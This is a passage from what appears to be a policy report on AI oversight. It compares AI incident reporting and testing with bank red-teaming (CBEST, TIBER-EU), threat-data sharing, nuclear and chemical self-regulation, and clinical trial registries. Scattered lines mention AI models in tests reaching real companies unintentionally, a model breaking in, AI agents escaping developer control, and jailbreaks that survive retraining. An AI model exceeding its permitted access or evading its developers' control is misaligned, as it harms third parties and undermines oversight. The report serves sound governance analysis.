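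A registry could close that gap by requiring reports from contractors as well as developers. Irregular could then have filed one report covering every affected client, and an omitted client would have been easier to spot. Reports about an unfixed fault would have to go only to people who could act on them.

The dates need much less protection. The registry could publish when each incident happened, when the developer found out, and when the developer or contractor told the affected party and the authorities. Meta could supply all of these dates for its own case without revealing how its model got in.

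## Bank red-team tests and a US threat-data exchange

Companies that test banks attack real systems on purpose, with the bank's permission and its regulator's knowledge, whereas the AI models in Irregular's tests reached real companies by mistake. The Bank of England and its Prudential Regulation Authority have run a programme of such bank tests, called CBEST, with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) since 2014. In 2018 the European Central Bank (ECB) published TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), a framework modelled on CBEST.

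Testers in an ordinary penetration test look for technical flaws, often in a single system. In a threat-led test, they choose a likely attacker and use its methods against the whole institution, including its staff.

### Agreeing on a target

UK regulators usually choose which firms are tested, but a firm can ask for a test and an incident can prompt one, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. The Bank's *CBEST Implementation Guide* sets out the rest of the process. After receiving a letter from the regulator, the firm has 40 working days to contact its supervisors. It then forms a control group of a few senior people, who manage the test and are the only staff who know about it. The security team has to respond as it would to a real attack.

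The regulator chooses which services to test, picking ones whose failure could threaten financial stability or seriously harm customers. Suppose it picks payments at a bank. The control group lists the systems that payments depend on, then it and the regulator agree on what the testers should attempt, such as redirecting a payment or reading confidential records. Because the regulator chooses the services, the bank can't easily steer the testers towards something unimportant or unusually well defended.

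The bank then hires one provider to gather intelligence and another to carry out the attack. Both need accreditation from the Bank of England and must employ people with certificates from CREST, a membership body for security companies. Nobody can start until the contracts are in place, partly because breaking into a computer without permission is a crime.

The bank pays its own examiners, a conflict of interest that also worries critics of AI auditing. CBEST partly deals with this by having each side report on the other. A provider should tell the regulator if the bank leaves vulnerable systems out of the scope, warns its security team or presses for a favourable report. The bank should tell CREST if a provider manipulates the results. The regulator can also ask to see every draft, so it could notice if a damaging finding disappeared between versions.

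### The covert attack

For about ten weeks, the intelligence provider studies the bank as an attacker would, avoiding direct contact with its systems where possible so it doesn't alert the security team. It looks for exposed servers, leaked data and details about staff, and works out who might attack the bank and how. It then writes fictional scenarios based on real attacks. In our example, a criminal gang might find an engineer's name and job online, send a convincing email to steal a password, and work its way towards the payment system. The provider must also consider attacks by insiders and through suppliers.

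If the intelligence provider finds a serious flaw at this stage, it must tell the control group immediately, and the bank can fix it. The attackers may later simulate the repaired flaw, so that an early warning does not put them at a disadvantage. The regulator holds a workshop to discuss the scenarios, and the intelligence reports are not final until they account for the regulator's comments.

Planning, carrying out and reviewing the attack takes about 14 more weeks. The testers attack live systems unless there are legal or ethical reasons not to, and usually update the control group and the regulator every week. The control group can halt the test at any time if it might damage a system or interrupt a service.

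Real attackers may have months to prepare, while the testers have a deadline. If the testers get stuck, the bank can give them a "leg up", such as a login for an internal account, so that they can test the next layer of defences. The regulator has to agree, and the testers must record the help in their report. This resembles testing a model with its safeguards removed. In both cases, readers need to know which barriers the testers overcame and which were removed for them.

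The testers normally deliver a draft report within two weeks of finishing. They also assess how well the bank's security team detected and responded to the attack, and the bank cannot vet that assessment before the regulator receives it. At a review workshop, the testers explain how far they got and what they might have achieved with more time.

### Replay and repair

TIBER-EU puts more emphasis on what the defenders learn. After the attack, the control group tells the security team about it, and the attackers and defenders go through it together. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) calls this purple teaming, because it combines the red team of attackers with the blue team of defenders. At our bank, the testers could show when they first used the stolen password, and the defenders could check whether their logs recorded it and why nobody received an alert. They could then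 change the alert and try the step again. CBEST's testers interview the security team after the attack, but the Bank of England's guide does not require a joint replay.

The bank next drafts a repair plan. Neither CBEST nor TIBER-EU gives the bank a pass or a fail. Under CBEST, the regulator comments on the draft, and the parties agree on revisions. The plan should cover technical fixes and who oversees them, and the bank should use the findings to check for similar problems in systems the testers did not attack. The project up to this point averages about nine to twelve months. The regulator then follows the repairs for another six to twelve months or longer, and the bank must officially confirm when it has completed them.

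CBEST is therefore designed to produce the fourth level of evidence, a changed safeguard, and to have an outsider check the change. The regulators presumably hold this evidence for each bank, but their public reports do not cover how many repairs banks complete on time or whether the repairs withstand a second attack.

### What the EU made compulsory

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025. It requires threat-led penetration tests at least every three years, as Regulation Tomorrow explains. Authorities identify which financial institutions must test, using criteria in detailed standards that took effect in July 2025, according to TRECCERT's *Threat-Led Penetration Testing (TLPT) Under DORA Is Now in Effect*. The ECB is the testing authority for the significant institutions, the large banks it supervises directly.

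The ECB revised TIBER-EU to align with the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) and made purple teaming mandatory (*TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA*, 2025). A bank can use a completed TIBER-EU test to comply with DORA if it also meets its authority's formal requirements.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) requires an outside intelligence provider for every test. Significant banks must also hire outside testers. Other institutions may use their own staff in exceptional cases, if the authority approves. An internal team needs a leader and at least two other members. All of them must have worked at the institution for the previous 12 months, and none may belong to the team that responds to incidents. An institution that has used internal testers twice in a row must hire outside testers for the next test. The ECB is concerned that internal testers already know what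 the security team can detect and may be less open about problems.

A bank that operates in several countries could face a separate test from each authority. To avoid this, a test manager from the leading authority signs an attestation that the test met TIBER-EU's mandatory requirements, and other authorities can then recognise the test. They can also take part in it. Even an authority that only observes receives the scope, a summary of the test, the repair plan and the attestation.

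The test manager can refuse to sign the attestation if, for example, the test has lost its secrecy or there are strong signs of foul play. The bank may still finish the test for its own benefit, but other authorities will not recognise it. Recognition depends on how the test was conducted rather than how well the bank performed, so a bank can get an attestation even if its defences failed badly, but should not get one if it did well because somebody warned its security team.

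TIBER-EU and CBEST differ in how closely they tie testing to supervision. For TIBER-EU, the ECB strongly encourages authorities to keep the people who oversee a test separate from those who supervise the bank, so that the bank can concentrate on learning. CBEST's regulatory teams include supervisors. A bank might speak more freely under TIBER-EU, but supervisors who attend CBEST workshops probably understand the repair plan better. No published comparison of the results exists.

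### Whether the same weaknesses recur

UK regulators combine the findings from each round of CBEST tests into an anonymised report so that untested firms can also learn from them. At first they kept the details from the public. The Bank of England's *2021 CBEST thematic findings* (2021), a covering letter, mentions more than 400 findings at 20 firms. The Bank's next letter, *2022 CBEST thematic findings* (2023), mentions more than 350 at 14 firms. The regulators first published the full report in 2023, according to the FCA.

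These figures average a little over 20 findings per firm in the first round and 25 in the second. The increase does not show that security got worse, because the regulators tested a different number of firms, and perhaps different kinds of firms. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* reports 469 "successful tactics" from 13 assessments, or about 36 each. That figure is not comparable with the earlier ones because it appears to count attackers' successful moves rather than weaknesses, and a single stolen password could allow several moves.

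The 2025 report's descriptions of common weaknesses are easier to compare with those in the Bank of England's *2023 CBEST Thematic* and *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024).

| Weakness | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed passwords | In easily accessible internal stores | On internal file shares and external platforms | In spreadsheets and open file shares |
| Poorly divided networks | Corporate networks not separated enough | "Flat" networks; development not separated from live systems | Critical systems not separated; development not separated from live systems |
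| Excessive access | Human and automated accounts with unnecessary privileges | Too few limits on administrators | Too few limits on administrators and automated accounts |
| Weak monitoring | Missing logs, or logs not kept long enough | Poorly tuned alerts; stolen data leaving unnoticed | Poorly tuned alerts; stolen data leaving unnoticed |
| Revealing information online | In job descriptions and on social media | In job descriptions on social media | In job descriptions or on social media |

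The same basic problems recur, and the 2023 report already described weaknesses in corporate networks as a recurring issue. One change was in threat intelligence operations, the everyday work of collecting and using information about attackers. Firms scored relatively poorly on this in 2023 and 2024, but in 2025 most rated it as their strongest area. However, firms score themselves first, and the intelligence provider then reviews the scores.

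The same weaknesses can recur in test results every year even if banks act on what the testers tell them. Suppose 60 banks all store passwords badly, and regulators test a different 12 each year. If every tested bank fixes the problem completely and no other bank learns from it, the regulators will find bad password storage at all 12 banks every year for five years, even as the number of vulnerable banks falls from 60 to zero.

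In that example, the tests work perfectly for the banks that take them, but other banks gain nothing from the reports. If the regulators had instead tested the same 12 banks every year, the same findings would mean that the repairs had failed. The real CBEST reports do not give the number of firms that had taken part before, so readers cannot tell which explanation is right. The reports also call weaknesses "common" without giving the number of firms that had them, so a weakness could have become much rarer between 2023 and 2025 and still have appeared in both reports.

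The regulators suspect that some repairs are too shallow. They warn in their 2025 report that a quick fix can leave the underlying cause in place, such as poor records of which systems a firm owns. For example, a bank could delete an exposed password without asking why an engineer had needed to write it down. To show how often this happens, the regulators could publish the share of firms with each weakness, separately for first and repeat tests. With about 13 firms a year, they might have to combine several years to protect anonymity.

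A critic quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* calls CBEST tests "limited point in time assessments" and recommends adding automated testing and closer tracking of repairs. Security consultancies sell such services, but he is right about the timing, because a bank can replace much of its software in the three years between tests.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme spreads information much faster and requires much less of the people who receive it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs the programme under a 2015 law that gives companies some legal protection when they share. Participants' computers automatically exchange "indicators", such as an internet address that attackers have used or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Companies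 join voluntarily and for free.

If a bank in Ohio detects an attack, a hospital in Texas could in principle block the attacker's address within minutes, which would be impossible with an annual report. But attackers can change addresses quickly. The hospital may also receive many indicators without knowing which ones are relevant to it, and nobody checks whether it blocks any of them.

The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that participation and the volume of shared indicators had both fallen since 2020. They fell partly because a major federal contributor had stopped sharing over security concerns, and partly because the agency had no strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that supplied data. One contributor's decision could therefore make the whole programme look much less active.

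The fall in volume does not directly measure lost protection, because one timely warning about a new method of attack might be worth more than a million outdated addresses. A smaller exchange could therefore be more useful. Counting the participants who contribute, and asking recipients which indicators led them to block something, would be a better way to judge its value. The figures on participation and volume reach the second level of evidence at most, because they do not show what anyone did with the indicators.

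The Frontier Model Forum has only six members, so it could be even more vulnerable to losing a contributor. Its members know each other, though, and can explain why a jailbreak matters, while a stream of addresses comes without explanation. Both schemes leave the response to the recipient. In a CBEST test, by contrast, the information concerns the bank's own systems, and a regulator later asks what the bank did about it.

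### What AI testing could borrow

The rules about conduct are the easiest parts of the bank tests to transfer to AI. An AI institute or independent assessor could agree the scope with the developer, record any help it received, and report attempts to influence the result. The developer could report the assessor if it suspected poor work. Institutes in several countries could also adopt TIBER-EU's attestation, so that a developer did not have to repeat the same test for each one. They would first need to agree on the mandatory requirements, which is harder for AI agents than for attacks on banks.

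Covert testing could be especially useful for checking a developer's own staff. Two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI's on-call team let a cyber test continue after an alert. In a CBEST-style exercise, a few executives could arrange for an agent to behave suspiciously in a contained environment and see whether on-call staff stopped it. If they didn't, a joint replay would show whether they had missed the alert, misunderstood it or lacked the authority to act.

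Other features depend on conditions that don't hold for AI developers. A bank knows which systems handle payments and what a diverted payment looks like. A general-purpose model can do many things its developer never planned, so it is harder to agree on a complete list of actions to test. The intelligence provider can also study decades of attacks on banks, while there are few real cases of AI agents escaping their developers' control. AI testers may therefore have to spend more time on theoretical possibilities, which CBEST's scenario writers try to avoid.

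Repairs also differ. A bank can cancel a stolen password and confirm that it no longer works, but a model trained to resist a particular jailbreak may still fail against a slightly different prompt.

The bank tests are also too slow for most model releases. The US framework of August 2026 gives the government up to 30 days with a model before release, while CBEST allows about 14 weeks for the attack phase alone. By the end of a full CBEST-style test, the developer might have replaced the model. The approach better suits safeguards that outlast any one model, such as monitoring, access controls and incident handling.

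Reports would be harder to anonymise because there are so few frontier developers. If a report described a weakness at one of five companies, readers could probably guess which one it was. Regulators could wait to publish until they had several years of findings, or name each company once it had fixed its weaknesses.

The largest difference is legal power. UK regulators can require a bank to take part in CBEST and can follow up its repairs through ordinary supervision. CAISI and UK AISI have voluntary agreements with developers and cannot order them to fix anything. The EU's AI Office can, so it could come closest to the banks' system. To do so, it would have to agree a repair plan with dates with the developer, then check that the repairs had worked.

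## Nuclear power and chemicals compared

In the bank tests, a regulator chooses what to test and follows up on the repairs. Companies in nuclear power and chemicals set up their own programmes after disasters, partly to spread good practice among competitors. The nuclear programme inspects its members, and a powerful regulator backs it. For more than a decade, the chemical programme let companies assess themselves and punished nobody, which makes it more like the voluntary AI schemes.

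### How nuclear operators inspect each other

After the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in 1979, a presidential commission concluded that nuclear plants needed to do more than meet the regulator's requirements. It told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", as GAO recounts, and the operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still regulates the plants and can order one to shut down.

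INPO periodically evaluates each nuclear plant against its own criteria and keeps the results private. But the chief executives of the companies that run the plants must attend a meeting to discuss the results, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), so an executive whose plant did badly has to face others who know it. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said that he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear units but was less clear about two of its coal-fired ones. Unlike members of the Frontier Model Forum, nuclear operators cannot decide which of their flaws the others hear about.

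INPO is not independent of the companies it inspects. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes a board of 12 chief executives and 2 presidents from member companies, who elect INPO's president. They could easily prefer a lenient inspector, but the possibility that private criticism will reach the regulator may help stop them. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) reports that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one of those cases the NRC inspected the plant and shut it down.

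Insurance may add a financial penalty, because an insurer could charge more to cover a plant that INPO rates poorly, even if the rating stays confidential. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place names Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, alongside INPO, as part of the "fabric" of how the industry works.

### The shutdown of Peach Bottom

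The Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant illustrates what INPO could and could not do alone. INPO's inspectors listed 431 shortfalls there, including 141 in how staff did their jobs, and found several operators reading unauthorised material. INPO's president, Zack Pate, told the company's management that nothing would improve until they personally acknowledged the need for change. He also warned that poor radiation controls might spread contamination beyond the site. This evaluation apparently came before the NRC ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987.

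By then, operators had been sleeping on the job, playing video games and fighting with rubber bands and paper balls, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group. When INPO visited again that October, it found little sign that the company had held its senior managers accountable. Three Mile Island Alert's *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom* quotes Pate calling the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation".

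The group opposes the company, so its own descriptions may be one-sided, but the quotations from INPO are damning on their own. INPO identified the problem but did not persuade the company to fix it. The NRC's order shut down the reactors, but after six months even that had produced little visible change in the company's top management.

### What the nuclear record can prove

The best-known study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes a transformation in nuclear safety after Three Mile Island and treats INPO as a success. Rees has also called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", because INPO could count on the NRC's power without using it often.

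Safety has continued to improve since then. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's trade association, NEI, reports 20 years of progress in worker safety, public safety and reliability. It credits the operators, the NRC and INPO, along with a change in how the NRC assesses risk. Place gives most of the credit to the operators' own teams.

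These causes are hard to separate because every US nuclear station takes part in INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that a programme's effect is difficult to identify when almost every company in an industry joins at once. The nuclear record is therefore evidence that failures fell, but only case histories and expert judgment connect the fall to INPO. The chemical industry offers a better test because most companies stayed out of its programme.

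### Responsible Care before outside checks

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the US public with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In the late 1980s, the main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it. By 2000, the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of the programme, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

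Members had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices, which covered pollution, accidents, workers' health, emergencies, transport and the safe use of products. The codes mostly required procedures rather than results. As King and Lenox note, a company could meet the requirement for continuing waste reduction by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so. A member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

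Outsiders found it hard to check what companies were doing. In 1992, campaigners asked 192 plants nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. When the campaigners repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to share the required information, according to Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. By then the association had introduced voluntary reviews by industry peers, but these checked a company's management systems and did not look for legal violations.

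Such a scheme can attract weak performers because membership helps shield them from criticism. For example, a company with a badly run plant could join, do very little, and cite its membership after an accident as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. It would benefit from the other members' good reputation as long as outsiders could not tell it apart from them. This form of nominal adoption is more deliberate than signing up and then losing the engineer.

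### Members' pollution

King and Lenox tested whether this happened. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database to which larger US factories must report their emissions of toxic chemicals whether or not they belong to Responsible Care. Their sample covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members tended to be large, so they owned about a third of the plants.

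The chemicals differed greatly in toxicity, so King and Lenox weighted each one by the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. That threshold is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same part of the industry. This kept a company from looking bad merely because making its products causes a lot of pollution.

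Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, as were large companies and those with well-known names. This fits the idea that companies joined to deflect criticism, but weak performers also had the most to learn, and companies that reported their emissions more carefully would have appeared to pollute more.

Members did not then improve faster than non-members, and in King and Lenox's simpler analysis they improved more slowly. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, a method that relies mostly on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50% over the decade, so a member could truthfully have advertised large reductions that had nothing to do with the programme.

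After 1990, non-members began to improve faster, while members continued at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may still have helped, mainly by drawing public attention to the companies outside it. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's overall progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. Yosie, defending the programme, replied that it had since replaced its old codes with a modern management system.

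The harder objection is that members' plants may have been unusually difficult to clean up, in which case a simple comparison would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this by looking at other plants with the same owner. If local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey helps persuade Dow to join, a Dow plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, for a reason unrelated to its own pollution. Plants like the one in Louisiana therefore provide a fairer test of the effect of membership.

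In an early draft, they found no significant average effect on pollution per employee, with plausible values ranging from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. In the published version, which covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, they estimated that members' pollution was 15.9% higher than it would otherwise have been. The change between versions is a reason not to rely on the exact figure, and the method fails if, for example, what Dow learns in New Jersey also helps it clean up in Louisiana. But three analyses with different methods did not find the improvement the programme promised.

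### Members' accidents

After BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, a national commission recommended that oil and gas drillers set up a programme modelled on Responsible Care. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran write in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* that nobody had yet tested whether Responsible Care itself reduced accidents. They studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and counted accidents that killed at least one worker or put three in hospital.

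Members' plants had 1.59 of these accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 for non-members, but they were also larger and perhaps more dangerous to begin with. After adjusting for such differences and for who chose to join, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that the programme cut members' accidents by 69%, to 1.32 per 100 plants from the 4.31 they would have had without it.

This would be evidence of the fifth level, reduced harm, but it is fairly weak. The result was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually use, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. The estimate also depends on an adjustment which implies that members' plants would otherwise have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members' plants actually did. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction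 fell from 2.99 accidents per 100 plants to 0.66.

The benefit may also have been temporary. Li and colleagues applied a similar method to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction. Perhaps the programme worked mainly for its earliest members, or perhaps other companies caught up.

If both sets of results are right, the same programme reduced accidents while members' pollution rose relative to other companies'. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute this to each goal's costs and benefits to a company. A chief executive who has to sign a safety report and discuss it with other executives may start asking why pressure keeps building up in a tank. Workers have a strong interest in preventing accidents, and fewer accidents mean lower insurance and legal costs. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and the law did not limit some of the chemicals in the database, so a company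 could spend a lot for little benefit.

This explains why pollution might not fall, but not why it would rise. The cover that membership provides could explain the rise. A company that can point to its membership faces less outside pressure and may put less effort into controlling pollution.

Something similar could happen with AI. A developer has its own reasons to adopt a shared test that catches embarrassing failures before customers do. It has much less reason to adopt one that might delay a profitable release to protect people who are not its customers. A scheme's success with the first kind of test would be weak evidence that it works for the second.

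### What certification changed

From 2005, the association required members to hire accredited outside auditors and renew their certificates every three years. This addressed the criticism that companies were grading themselves. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview* still tells readers not to "just take our word for it" and points to the audits.

Researchers tested whether certification helped by comparing how much members' plants changed after 2005 with how much other chemical plants changed over the same years. A preliminary draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) found no significant effect on emissions. The published version, which followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, also found no discernible average effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation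 of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found a similar result for accidents at 1,136 plants.

These results do not prove that the audits were useless. Severe accidents are rare, so a small improvement would be hard to detect. There may also have been less left to gain, because laws covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, according to Vidovic and colleagues.

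The most likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and measuring progress, not whether its emissions were below a given level. A company with modest goals could therefore pass an honest audit. An auditor who certifies that an AI developer follows its own safety framework would face the same problem if the framework required very little.

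### Whether sanctions made the difference

The usual explanation for the contrast between the two industries is that INPO, unlike Responsible Care, had sanctions behind it. King and Lenox offer this as a hypothesis and suggest that well-informed outsiders should impose the sanctions. King adds in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes also need impartial checks and a forum for agreeing new rules. Certification gave Responsible Care outside checks, apparently with little effect, so checks alone do not seem to be enough.

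But a comparison of two industries cannot establish that sanctions were the cause, because nuclear power and chemicals differ in several other ways.

Shared reputation helps to explain why both the nuclear and chemical industries founded self-regulation programmes, but not why the results differed. An accident at one nuclear plant can harm every operator, so operators have a strong reason to press a careless competitor to improve. Rees's title, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared fate. Chemical companies also shared a reputation, but programme members' pollution did not fall faster than non-members'. Lenox (2004) notes in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each company is tempted to leave the work to others. A trade association can also protect the industry's reputation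 through public relations without reducing pollution.

Both industries also faced the threat of regulation, but it worked differently in each. Chemical companies feared new laws, which would apply to careful and careless companies alike. One company could not prevent such a law by behaving well, and would be no worse off than its competitors if the law passed. The NRC could shut down a particular plant, so a careless operator had much more to lose than a careful one. This supports the case for sanctions, provided they fall on the company responsible.

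The number of companies probably mattered as well. Suppose a company can spend $1 million to prevent $30 million of damage to the industry's reputation, and all companies would share that damage equally. With 10 companies, each saves $3 million, so any of them would gain by paying for the work alone. With 150, each saves only $200,000 and would rather somebody else paid. Large companies have more at stake than this example assumes, which may be why they joined Responsible Care more often. A few executives in a room are also easier to confront than 150. Government regulation also limited competition between nuclear operators, so they lost less by helping each other.

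Finally, companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, and many weak performers did. INPO covered every plant, so its members could not be better or worse than the industry as a whole. Self-selection into Responsible Care may explain part of the poor record that King and Lenox found, but attempts to correct for it did not reveal any reduction in pollution. Self-selection matters far more for the findings on accidents, where the apparent benefit depends on the correction.

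If the accident results are right, Responsible Care reduced accidents without expelling anyone, which also complicates the case for sanctions. Lawsuits, insurance and government penalties already made accidents expensive for the companies that had them, so the association may not have needed penalties of its own. A more careful conclusion is that these programmes work best when failure is expensive for the company that fails, whoever imposes the cost.

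Frontier AI developers are few, like nuclear operators, but they compete hard with each other, like chemical companies. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could fairly easily copy INPO's inspections and meetings of chief executives, but not the NRC. Under the current plan, it would have no backing from a government body that could stop a careless member.

AI also has no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory. King and Lenox could discover that members were doing no better than non-members only because the law made both report the same emissions in the same way. They warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. A law that required every large developer to report serious incidents, whether or not it had joined an industry program, would let researchers make this comparison for AI.

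## Trial registries and hospital safety programmes in medicine

Medicine has public data similar to the data King and Lenox used to judge Responsible Care. Researchers list their drug trials in open registries, often because the law requires it, so anyone can compare a trial's plan with the published paper. Hospitals have also shared safety practices through large programmes, and researchers have counted deaths and infections before and after those programmes.

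### Naming the main outcome in advance

A clinical trial tests a treatment on volunteers. Researchers usually measure many things, such as deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and days in hospital. The outcome the trial is mainly meant to test is called the primary outcome, and the others are called secondary outcomes.

If researchers can choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, a useless treatment can easily look good. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a team measures ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. If the team has to name its primary outcome beforehand, it has a 5% chance of a lucky success. That rises to 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%, if it can pick any outcome that shows a benefit. The same calculation applies to an attacker who tries a jailbreak many times.

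Registration makes this commitment public. Before the trial starts, the team enters its outcomes in a registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which keeps the earlier versions of each entry. If the team registers heart attacks as its primary outcome and then publishes a paper about blood pressure, readers can discover the change by checking the registry entry. The team may have a good reason for the change, such as a measurement that turned out to be unreliable. CONSORT, a widely endorsed set of guidelines for reporting trials, allows such changes as long as the team declares and explains them in the paper.

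A registry also makes it harder to hide a whole trial. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) gives the example of the antidepressant paroxetine. In 2004, its manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, settled a $2.5 million lawsuit for suppressing results showing that the drug increased suicidal thoughts in children. If a trial is registered, outsiders at least know that it took place and can ask for the results.

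### Why positive results became rare

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and circulatory disease, all funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. The trial investigators registered all of the later trials before publishing the results, but none of the earlier ones.

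The best evidence that registration contributed to the fall comes from the secondary outcomes. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart or circulatory health. If those teams had been free to call that measure their primary outcome, about half of the later trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier rate.

But many other things changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The NHLBI became more closely involved in designing and running trials. Journals also began to demand fuller reporting, so even if openness caused the fall, the registry may account for only part of it. Kaplan and Irvin found no sign that researchers had switched to stronger comparison treatments, since about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. They conclude that they cannot say registration caused the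 fall.

About half of the earlier trials had a physical measurement, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, as their primary outcome, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. This change does not explain the fall, even though it is often easier for a drug to change a measurement than to prevent deaths. Among trials whose primary outcome was deaths, heart attacks or similar events, roughly 7 of the 14 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

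The dates are another difficulty, because 12 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created ClinicalTrials.gov. Those teams must have registered after the work had begun, so the registry can't have shaped their original choice of outcomes. It could still have stopped them from changing those outcomes after they saw the results.

A fairer test would compare registered and unregistered trials from the same years. Kaplan and Irvin could not do this because no period in their sample contained both.

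### Journals that did not check

Registration can prevent selective reporting only if somebody looks at the entry. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each paper with its pre-trial plan, using the full protocol if it was public and the registry entry if not. When they found an undeclared change, they sent the journal a short correction letter.

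They found undeclared changes in 58 of the 67 trials. Across the trials, 76% of primary outcomes and 55% of secondary outcomes were reported correctly. The trial reports also included an average of 5.4 new outcomes each that were not declared as new.

| Journal | Trials checked | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Trials needing a letter | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
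| *British Medical Journal* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *Journal of the American Medical Association* (*JAMA*) | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

The samples from the first two journals are too small to support strong conclusions about either journal. The *New England Journal* reported primary outcomes far more accurately than *The Lancet*, but published none of the letters. *The Lancet* published most of them, after an average of 150 days, by which time many doctors would already have read the original papers.

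CONSORT listed all five journals as endorsers, though the *New England Journal* said it had never required authors to comply. Its editors added that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. That comparison took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial, which is reasonable work for a journal before publication but a lot to ask of every doctor who reads the paper. *JAMA*'s editors considered errors in the registry a problem for the people who run it. Both journals had published dozens of unplanned outcomes but said they lacked space to report every planned one.

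The editors of *Annals* argued more convincingly that planning outcomes in advance matters but "is not an altar at which to worship", because a plan can turn out to be wrong. That is true, and CONSORT allows authors to change outcomes if they declare the changes. But authors declared only about 14% of the new outcomes they added.

The editors also complained that registry entries could be vague or out of date. This is a real weakness, since only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the trial that could be checked instead. For one trial in *Annals*, Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol, so readers could not tell which set the authors had promised to follow.

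Goldacre and colleagues did not assess whether the changes made treatments look better, but they cite an earlier review of 27 similar studies, eight of which had examined this. In half of the trials in those eight studies, the changes favoured significant results. Undeclared changes can therefore distort the published evidence, although many of the 58 trials may still have reached the right conclusion.

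At the time of this check, the US and several other places already required registration by law, and the journals had publicly committed themselves to accurate reporting. Neither measure was enough without someone to compare the registry entry with the paper. The reports that AI developers file with the OECD are even harder to check, because they describe a company's practices without a dated plan to compare them with.

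### A legal deadline without fines

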